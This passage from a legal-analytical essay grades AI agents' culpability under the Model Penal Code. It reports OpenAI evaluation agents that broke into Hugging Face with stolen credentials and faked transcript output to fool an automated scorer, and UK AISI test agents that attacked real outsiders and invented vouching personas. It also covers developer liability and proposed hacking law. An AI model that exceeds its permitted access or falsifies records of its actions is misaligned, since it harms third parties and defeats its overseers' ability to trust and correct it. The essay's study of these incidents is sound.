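This stopped few of the agents. Of the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in. At least one saw that another agent seemed to have uploaded malicious files to Hugging Face, recognised this as malicious activity and decided to stay away.

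Other agents objected only to particular acts. One had a key that could restart or delete servers Hugging Face was using. It left the servers alone because it saw serious ethical risks, but it kept using stolen credentials. Another asked its peers whether it could email a dataset's owner to request access, and a second agent vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating a person to get into a system). Judging by its name on the board, the agent that vetoed the email had found the first working Hugging Face passwords and the first way into the company's servers.

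Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, and none did.

It is much less clear whether the agents considered the harm the break-in would do to Hugging Face. The investigators had an AI model search all of the roughly 1,300 transcripts twelve times, each time for a different kind of behaviour, such as deceiving humans or helping other agents. None of the searches was for agents weighing that harm. The agent that left the servers alone is the clearest published sign that any of them considered it.

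### Grading each element

An offence that fits these facts would have three elements: entering the company's systems (the conduct), having no permission to do so (the circumstance) and causing the company a loss (the result).

The agents that got in did so purposely, because breaking in was a means to the information they wanted. Many had only a vague hope of finding something useful. One coordinating agent told others to look for a link between Hugging Face's systems and its own test, while noting that there probably wasn't one. They still acted purposely, because purpose doesn't require a good chance of success, as with the poor shot.

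Some of the 700 agents only did supporting work, such as searching the internet for leaked Hugging Face passwords, and did not enter anything themselves. They are closer to accomplices. An agent that posts a stolen password for its peers wants them to use it, so it has the purpose that the Code requires, unlike the shopkeeper who cares only about selling his crowbar.

The circumstance element, lack of permission, is a little harder to establish. The agents' remarks about scope concern what OpenAI had allowed, but the missing permission was Hugging Face's. But an agent that was using other people's passwords, and knew that its instructions didn't cover Hugging Face, had no other reason to think Hugging Face had given it permission. That is enough for knowledge under the Code's "high probability" rule, so the agents that wrote these remarks knew they had no permission.

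For agents that wrote nothing of the kind, a reviewer would have to infer what they knew. Some may have taken their peers' messages as instructions. One researcher told Wijk and colleagues that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain why. An agent that sincerely believed its peers could authorise the attack would not have acted knowingly, though it might have acted recklessly.

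Quite a few agents could have thought the attack was part of the task. The search for awareness of the limits found none that did, but it covered only 10 to 30 transcripts. If 30 randomly chosen agents include none with that belief, up to about 10% of all the agents could still hold it, at the usual 95% confidence level. With a sample of 10, the limit is about 26%. The upper limit is therefore roughly 70 to 180 of the 700 agents. The real uncertainty is greater, because the transcripts came from an early set that OpenAI had picked out, and an AI model checked them.

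The parts of Hugging Face's loss don't all get the same grade. The agents set out to copy private data, so if the copying itself counts as a loss, they caused it purposely. Hugging Face also had to shut the agents out and replace stolen credentials, but this clean-up was a side effect that nobody's plan depended on.

Nobody has published an agent's forecast of the clean-up, but it would have depended on the chance of discovery. A company that discovers a break-in is almost certain to spend time and money on it, so a clean-up is about as likely as discovery. With 0.95 as the working threshold for practical certainty, an agent that thought discovery was 97% likely caused the cost knowingly. An agent that put it at 40% was reckless, since a better test score doesn't justify the risk. An agent that never considered the risk was negligent at most.

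Recklessness or negligence seems more likely than knowledge. The agents rarely wrote about avoiding detection by people, which suggests few of them had thought much about Hugging Face's staff finding out.

The seriousness of an offence is set by the lowest grade of culpability on any material element. If the offence requires only entry without permission, an agent that got in and wrote that it was out of scope would be graded at knowledge. If the offence also requires a loss, such as the cost of the clean-up, the grade probably drops to recklessness or negligence.

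### Different agents, different grades

"Knowingly" would be the wrong grade for many of the agents. The table below grades five kinds of behaviour from the two accounts. "Loss" means the cost of the clean-up unless the table lists another harm.

| What the agent did | Entering the systems | Lacking permission | Loss to Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote that the attack was out of scope, then broke in | Purpose | Knowledge | Recklessness if it foresaw the cost but wasn't practically certain of it; negligence at most if it didn't foresee it |
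| Broke in on another agent's orders and wrote nothing about scope | Purpose | Unclear; knowledge only if its actions show it | The same |
| Used stolen credentials but refused to restart or delete servers | Purpose | Knowledge | No grade for an outage, which it avoided; the same as above for the clean-up |
| Read stolen data that other agents had already posted in public | It didn't enter | Depends on what it knew about the source | Probably none of its own |
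| Declined to take part | It didn't enter | No grade without the conduct | None |

That agent's refusal to restart servers counts in its favor for only one harm. It doesn't lower the grade for entering, just as a burglar who takes care not to wake the children has still broken into the house.

### How far can reviewers trust the record?

The reasoning an agent writes before it acts is not guaranteed to reflect what drives the action. "Peers doing it" might have been the deciding factor, or it might have been an excuse for something the agent would have done alone.

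There is some reason to think the agents' reasoning was candid. They worked hard to fake the record of their actions but showed no interest in faking their reasoning, apparently because they thought no scorer would read it. Wijk and colleagues searched for faked reasoning and found none. An agent's remark that the attack is out of scope is therefore good evidence that it knew this. But candid reasoning can leave things out, so an agent's failure to mention Hugging Face's losses is poor evidence that it didn't foresee them.

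The published wording is also incomplete. OpenAI limited the investigators to thirty verbatim snippets of reasoning, so they paraphrased the others and marked the parts they weren't sure they understood. A paraphrase can lose a word like "probably", which might determine whether the grade is knowledge or recklessness.

Some records of what the agents did are false. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contain actions the agents faked, for example by making the transcript show one command while the computer ran another. All the fakes the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but the investigators can't rule out subtler ones. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use, whereas Wijk and colleagues found faked output in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Both could be right if the graders and monitors use different logs from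 those transcripts.

The faked records affect grading mainly by making the evidence of the agents' conduct less reliable. The faking can also be graded separately, as purposeful, because the agents that did it were trying to fool the automated scorer. Both accounts contain little evidence that they also wanted to fool people.

The investigators also had little time. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices, and OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could redact anything that wasn't public. On their second visit, their transcripts still covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. For the third, OpenAI supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had, and the share rose to just over 90%. They never got to question the research model that drove the attack. They admit worrying that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, but they stand by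 their conclusions.

The most serious weakness for grading is that the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, to read the transcripts. They did so because many of the transcripts run to millions of tokens (the short pieces of text that a language model processes). They caught the model making mistakes and found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about.

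One agent submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding description. An AI reader's write-up did not make clear that this was deceptive. Another AI reader suggested that the agent might have believed the code's owner had approved the change. If so, the agent wouldn't have known that it lacked permission, and its grade on that element would fall. At least two people should independently read the passages that a grade depends on, because readers in experiments often confuse neighbouring grades.

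### What would reruns add?

The transcripts can't show what the agents would have done if the break-in had harmed nobody. To apply the counterfactual test, an investigator could build an unused copy of Hugging Face's systems and tell the agent that breaking into it would harm nobody. The agent would probably still break in, because its plan didn't depend on the company losing anything. Few people doubt that the clean-up was a side effect, and this result would confirm it.

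Reviewers would learn more from giving the agents the scorer's code at the start, which would help settle the disagreement about motive. The investigators' account would look right if the agents then left Hugging Face alone, and OpenAI's would look right if they attacked anyway and stopped only when they had the solutions.

Investigators could also give the agent a harmless way to get the same information, but make it use more of the agent's budget. The most extra budget the agent would use on this option would show roughly how much weight it gave the company's losses. To check whether the agent could foresee those losses, investigators could tell it to avoid causing outsiders any losses, give it no other new information, and see whether it stayed out of Hugging Face.

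OpenAI has run something close to this last test. After the incident, it measured how often models attack systems outside their task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall to less than 1% of its earlier level when the models ran with the instructions and software from OpenAI's coding product. Those instructions encourage models to stay within bounds. This suggests that the models could recognise the limits all along, but OpenAI changed the software too, so the instructions may not explain the whole drop. The test also doesn't measure whether the models foresaw any loss to Hugging Face.

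A full set of reruns would be difficult. OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted the research model, and says even its own researchers can't use it. GPT-5.6 Sol is available, but an agent running alone wouldn't have hundreds of other agents around it, so investigators would have to recreate the message board. Some agents might also work out that the copy was a test and behave better than they otherwise would.

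### The UK institute's test runs

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported a smaller incident in August. It had run a cybersecurity evaluation 122 times between 25 and 28 July, using seven models. In ten runs, agents acted against real people and organisations on the live internet without authorisation. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

Lack of permission is harder to grade here than at Hugging Face. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and, according to Out-Law News, hadn't explicitly told them what was prohibited. The agents could still have known that strangers hadn't agreed to take part, but they didn't knowingly ignore an instruction.

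The most serious case shows why each circumstance needs its own grade. A Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for the code, which the project's developer refused. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes the agent's reasoning that GitHub, the website that hosts the project, was "genuinely real". Yet the agent seems to have decided that the developers were part of the test. If that belief was sincere, it deceived them purposely without knowing that they were outsiders. If it noticed a substantial chance that they were outsiders and carried on, it was reckless about that fact. AISI isn't sure when the agent understood that its actions were real, so the 19 unsanctioned actions may well fall into several grades.

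Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that three Anthropic models had already reacted differently to the same question. A configuration error let them reach real companies' systems during tests that should have been sealed off from the internet. Opus 4.7 recognised that the systems were real and kept attacking, so it acted with knowledge. Mythos 5 noted that it would be carrying out a real attack, then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation. If that belief was sincere, it didn't have knowledge, but it had seen the risk and never reconsidered it, which looks reckless. The newest model concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic says that even this model went further than it should have, so a reviewer would still have to grade what it did before it stopped.

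## Can the grades apply to something that is not a legal person, and who answers for it?

Grading the Hugging Face agents meant writing sentences such as "the agent knew it had no permission", and many lawyers would object to the word "knew". *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an article for business clients by the American law firm Dickinson Wright, points out that nobody can sue, fine or jail an AI agent, because it isn't a person. If an agent can't be guilty, what could a grade of culpability mean for it?

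### The objection that nobody is there to blame

The strongest form of the objection concerns minds rather than legal status. Someone who acts knowingly sees a reason to stop, the harm to somebody else, and goes ahead anyway, which is why people resent it. Something that could never have cared about that reason hasn't ignored it. If an engineer enters a 0.99 probability that a town will fall ill into a spreadsheet and connects the cell to a valve, the spreadsheet isn't aware of the danger. On this view, the grades describe ways of failing other people, and "a knowing agent" is a figure of speech, like "a cruel winter". The Model Penal Code's wording supports this view, since its definitions of purpose and recklessness use the words "conscious" and "consciously".

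Much of this is about blame, which criminal law already separates from state of mind. In England, a child under ten can't be guilty of any crime. But a nine-year-old who pushes his brother into a pond to get his bicycle has pushed him on purpose, and a social worker who recorded the push as an accident would be wrong. A man who kills his neighbour because he is convinced God ordered it kills purposely, though a jury may acquit him because he couldn't appreciate that it was wrong.

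The child and the deluded man are conscious, though, and an AI agent may not be. This part of the objection does apply to classification, and the best reply is to stop claiming that the agent literally has the mental state a grade names. When reviewers grade the plant agent as knowing, they mean that its model contained a forecast of illness with a probability above 0.95 and that it could have used the forecast when it chose. They don't need to decide whether the agent has experiences. Operators can still use the grade to work out what to repair and how the agent is likely to behave next. Anyone who wants to keep the word "knowledge" for conscious beings can write "the equivalent of knowledge" with little loss of meaning.

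The table sorts the common objections by how far they reach.

| Objection | Does it count against punishing the agent? | Does it count against classifying its conduct? |
|---|---|---|
| It can't understand a charge or answer it | Yes | No, because a small child can't either |
| It has no money or freedom to lose | Yes | No |
| Its developers gave it its objective | Yes | No, though it matters for who answers |
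| It isn't conscious | Yes | Only if the grades keep the Code's literal meaning |
| It has no forecast or stable objective for anyone to find | Yes | Yes, for that agent and that harm |

The last row is the most serious, because a looser definition of "knowledge" doesn't help with an agent that never forecasts the harm.

### Judging the people behind the agent

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, law professors at Yale, argue in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) that liability should not depend on the AI agent's state of mind. They worry that if liability requires intention and AI programs have none, people could escape liability by using AI. They compare a program to an agent in the older legal sense, someone who acts on another's behalf, except that the program creates risks without intending anything.

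Courts would hold AI agents to objective standards. They might require reasonable care, impose strict liability, or presume that an actor intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its conduct. In practice, the people and organisations that design, deploy and use the agents would have to meet these standards.

Objective standards seem right for deciding who pays. A court can compensate a poisoned town without knowing whether the plant agent needed the residents to be ill. But preventing the next outbreak requires knowing this, because free water filters work only if the agent was indifferent to the illness. Objective standards can't distinguish the two cases, since both agents ran the dirty plan for three units of output. Presuming that agents intend the foreseeable consequences of their actions would label both illnesses intended.

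Ayres and Balkin limited their claim to the AI programs that existed when they wrote. The agents that attacked Hugging Face picked a target, divided the work and broke in to learn about a scorer, so it is harder to argue that they had no intentions in any useful sense.

Companies are the usual example of something without a mind of its own that can be guilty of a crime requiring intent. American federal courts have convicted companies of such crimes since 1909. They treat an employee's crime as the company's if he committed it in the course of his job and at least partly for the company's benefit. But the intent still comes from a human, so the example is limited evidence that the grades can apply to software.

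A 1987 case comes closer. Bank of New England had failed to report a customer's large cash withdrawals, and the trial judge told the jurors that if three employees each knew a different part of the reporting rules, the bank knew them all. The appeal court approved the instruction. So a company can "know" something that no one person in it knows, and "knowledge" here means the information the organisation holds. Lawyers accept this because otherwise firms would benefit from keeping their staff ignorant.

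### Could the agent itself be liable?

Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch made the best-known case for punishing AI in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), but rejected the idea. They consider harms that would be crimes if a person had caused them, but for which nobody can identify a human wrongdoer. Drawing on corporate and strict liability, they argue that punishing the AI would be coherent and might deter developers and express society's condemnation. They preferred modest changes to the criminal laws that apply to people, and perhaps wider civil liability, because punishing AI could be costly and would require radical changes to the law.

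Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor, in *AI Systems Under Criminal Law* (2020), ask separately whether an AI system can perform a guilty act, whether it can have the matching mental state, and whether it has the capacities needed for responsibility. Separating these questions supports using the grades to classify harm, because a system could meet the first two requirements and fail the third, as a nine-year-old can.

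Nerantzi and Sartor accept in *Hard AI Crime* (2024) that there may be nobody to punish for harm caused by an AI agent. Their example is a trading agent that manipulates a market despite its designer's best efforts to prevent it. They propose a scheme, separate from criminal law, that relies on deterrence instead of blame. An agent that counts sanctions against an action can respond to them, whether or not it makes sense to blame it.

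In the plant case, suppose the agent loses 20 units whenever investigators trace an outbreak to it, and they trace one in five. Its expected loss per outbreak is 4 units, so plan A scores 100 − 0.99 × 4 = 96.04, plan B scores 97 − 0.01 × 4 = 96.96, and the agent switches to plan B, the clean plan.

Suppose the agent can halve its chance of being traced by releasing the waste at night, giving up 0.5 units to do so. Plan A then scores 99.5 − 0.99 × 2 = 97.52, so the agent poisons the town and hides it. If its operators had instead given the illness itself a weight of 4, the agent would gain nothing by hiding it. The sanction also works only if someone has put it into the agent's objective. Anyone able to do that could usually put the illness there directly, though it might take the law to persuade them to do either.

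### One harm, two grades

Because the agent can't be punished, lawyers look to the people behind it. Each actor needs a separate grade, so the agent's grade shouldn't simply be passed on to those people. *Panel* (Keith, 2026) reports that legal and technology experts at a panel in Washington warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent because its agent broke the law.

In every row of the next table, the plant agent ran the dirty plan with a forecast of 0.99. The last column assumes that a resident died and that a prosecutor can prove the other elements.

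| What the developer did | Agent's grade | Developer's grade | Developer's likely offence under the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw the agent pick dirty plans in tests, realised that it might well do so near a town, and sold it anyway | Knowledge | Recklessness | Manslaughter |
| Never tested what the agent did when output and health conflicted, as any careful developer would have | Knowledge | Negligence | Negligent homicide |
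| Tested it thoroughly and built in a health limit, which the plant's owner secretly removed | Knowledge | Blameless | None |

In the last row, the owner may have a grade even though the developer has none. If the health limit had instead failed because of a fault that no reasonable test would have found, there might be no guilty person, even though the agent's forecast was just as confident. Abbott and Sarch had this case in mind.

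A developer could also share the agent's grade. If its engineers read the 0.99 forecast before the valve opened but still started the plant, they caused the illness knowingly.

The people who deploy an agent can also have a higher grade than the agent. Lagioia and Sartor discuss an online shopping bot, the Random Darknet Shopper. In 2014, a pair of artists gave it $100 in bitcoin a week to spend on random items from an illegal online market, and they exhibited whatever arrived. It bought ecstasy pills. The bot had no forecast of what it was buying, so it gets no grade for buying drugs. The artists could hardly have been surprised by what arrived. Swiss police seized the exhibits, but the prosecutor did not bring charges, accepting that the artists had wanted to start a public debate. In the Code's terms, the prosecutor's decision was a judgment about whether the risk was justified.

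### What American hacking law requires

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American hacking law, is a good test of this separation because several of its offences set a different mental requirement for each element. One makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and thereby "recklessly" cause damage. Another covers the same kind of access when it causes damage and loss, with no mental requirement for the harm. If the Hugging Face agents had been people, failing to think about the clean-up would not have been a defence under this second offence.

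A law firm, Alston & Bird (2026), agrees that a human who knowingly did the same would have committed a crime. But it considers the agent's case more complex, because a rogue agent may not be acting with malice but just pursuing its assigned goal by methods outside its scope. This difference in motive doesn't affect the agent's grade, because the grades don't depend on motive.

In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) raised in August the difficult question of whether a company might be liable under the Act when the "actor" is an autonomous agent. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the long reports on the break-in, they would read like an indictment with the defendant's own confession (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*).

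Ohm's substitution works because a court can treat an employee's intent as the company's, but it can't easily do that with software. Dickinson Wright's lawyers point out that the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law on acting for others, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it. That stops a company from claiming that its agent acted on its own. But an instrument has no state of mind for a court to attribute to the company, so the company's guilt depends on what its people knew.

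The Justice Department says prosecutors must show that, when the access took place, the defendant knew the facts that made it unauthorised. Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to hack anyone. Leonard Bailey, who once led a cybersecurity unit in the department, told Johnson that he wouldn't consider a charge under the Act as it stands.

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, thinks a company can plead ignorance only once. He argues that after a second, third or fourth incident, the company knows what its agents can do, so its culpability for another break-in is at least knowing.

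Knowing that an agent *can* break into other people's systems is awareness of a risk, which supports recklessness rather than knowledge. Running many agents could raise the grade to knowledge. Suppose a developer starts 10,000 agents and, based on its own records, each has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking into an outside system. The developer should expect about ten break-ins, and the chance of none is less than one in ten thousand. If it had that figure and no good reason for taking the individual risks, the rule proposed earlier for a long series of small risks would count the series as knowing.

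Even so, a CFAA conviction would be hard to get. The developer would be sure that some agent would enter some system, but it wouldn't be aware of the facts about any particular access at the time. Its grade under the Code could therefore be higher than any a prosecutor could prove under the CFAA.

### California and "an AI did it"

Since January 2026, California has barred civil defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They keep their other defences, such as arguing that the harm wasn't foreseeable.

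Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in California in September 2026 under the state's computer fraud and unfair competition laws. According to Dickinson Wright, LASST's position is that OpenAI can't avoid the consequences by claiming that "an AI did it". The 2026 rule helps LASST on that point. But state hacking laws generally require intentional or knowing conduct, and removing a defence doesn't prove that anyone acted intentionally or knowingly. LASST would still have to show what people at OpenAI knew, or persuade the court to accept something less.

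OpenAI replies that it published a technical report, slowed its development work and held back a model that failed its safety standards. These steps might show that it became more careful, but they are little evidence of what its staff knew in July, before it took them.

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has also sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. He calls OpenAI's product "reckless" in the everyday sense. Under the Code, only the people who released the product could be reckless, but Uthmeier may not have to show that they were, because his suit relies on consumer protection law.

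### Whose recklessness does the AI Agent Accountability Act mean?

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want to close the gap with a federal law, the AI Agent Accountability Act. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, the bill would apply parts of the CFAA to operators who knowingly run an AI agent that "recklessly causes" hacking damage or loss.

Read as ordinary English, the summary requires the agent itself to be reckless. Hawley's own description in a newspaper column attributes the recklessness to people instead. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* quotes him as writing that the law would make companies liable when they "design the agents in a reckless fashion", and users liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way". His description is also a summary, so only the bill's own wording can settle the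 question.

A third possibility is that the new bill would require an operator to know that his agent was reckless. In 2009, the U.S. Supreme Court held that a law against knowingly using the "identification of another person" applies only if the user knows that the identification belongs to a real person. "Knowingly" therefore covered the words after it as well, and a court could read the new bill in the same way.

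The choice of reading decides real cases. In each row below, an agent crashes a customer's server.

| What happened | If the agent must be reckless | If the operator must be reckless | If the operator must know that the agent is reckless |
|---|---|---|---|
| A florist's agent, chasing an unpaid bill, predicts a 30% chance of a crash and goes ahead. The florist had no reason to expect it. | Liable | Not liable | Not liable |
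| A firm switches off its agent's limits to save time, aware that a crash is quite likely. The agent never predicts one. | Not liable | Liable | Not liable |
| A firm reads in the logs that its agent gambles with customers' servers, and runs it again. | Liable | Liable | Liable |

The second reading is the most plausible. In the CFAA's present damage offence, the person who "recklessly causes damage" is the defendant, and the drafters may have reused the phrase. The second reading also avoids making the florist a criminal for using invoicing software. Under the first reading, a court that accepted the no-mind objection would conclude that software can't be reckless, so no operator could ever commit the offence. If a court did adopt the first reading, though, juries would have to grade an AI agent's state of mind, and the tests for forecasts and awareness would become evidence in criminal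 trials.

The standard for developers also varies between the accounts. Hawley's column mentions reckless design. According to MeriTalk's report on the column, prosecutors could charge companies that know their agents are capable of criminal conduct and fail to create reasonable safeguards. Under the announced bill, as MeriTalk later reported it, a developer need only have "had reason to know" of the agent's hacking capabilities. That standard is close to negligence and would cover a developer that never checked for those capabilities.

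Any company that sells a good coding agent probably has reason to know that the agent could hack something, so most cases against developers would depend on whether their safeguards were reasonable. Ayres and Balkin would presumably approve. But the penalties are criminal as well as civil, and Murphy says company heads could face prison. Neither account mentions that the Code requires a gross departure from reasonable care for criminal negligence.

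The senators announced the bill on 1 October 2026. Hawley's press release, as carried by Targeted News Service, says "announced", but Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported that they "have introduced" it, which is the formal step that starts a bill through Congress. The bill had apparently not passed by 9 November, when Dickinson Wright's lawyers wrote about what would happen "if it passes". Passage is uncertain because Donald Trump has repeatedly rejected proposals for more AI regulation. Even if Congress passes it, prosecutors couldn't use it for the July break-in, because the U.S. Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws.

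### Developer, user or nobody

Trump's officials prefer existing liability law to new rules. But Eastland (2026) writes in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that few precedents establish who pays for the damage done by rogue agents or how careful developers must be. A model's behaviour depends partly on its developer and partly on the user who instructs it, which makes responsibility harder to divide.

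Some companies are dividing responsibility by contract. Dickinson Wright describes a large AI provider whose updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such a clause can move the cost of a civil claim from one company to another, but it doesn't change the state of mind of the provider's staff, including whether they were aware of a serious risk.

Companies that use AI agents are unlikely to avoid responsibility by arguing that the software acted alone. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued in effect that its website chatbot was a separate entity, responsible for its own wrong answer. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for what the chatbot had told a passenger.

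When nobody intended a harm or could reasonably have prevented it, the grades can't be used to decide who should pay. The Washington panel discussed mandatory insurance for catastrophic AI risks, modelled partly on the Price-Anderson Act, the American law on insurance for nuclear accidents. Insurance compensates victims without requiring anyone to prove what an agent or its developer had in mind.

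In a July 2025 discussion paper on AI and the law, the Law Commission for England and Wales considers "liability gaps", where an AI system causes harm and no person or company is liable. It raises the possibility of giving some AI systems legal personality, but calls this a radical option, doubts that current systems are advanced enough to justify it, and makes no proposals for reform.

Legal personality would provide a defendant, but it wouldn't change the agent's grade, which depends on its forecast and its plan. It also wouldn't by itself provide any money. A town that won its case against the plant agent could collect only what the agent owned, so legislators would also have to require somebody to fund the agent.
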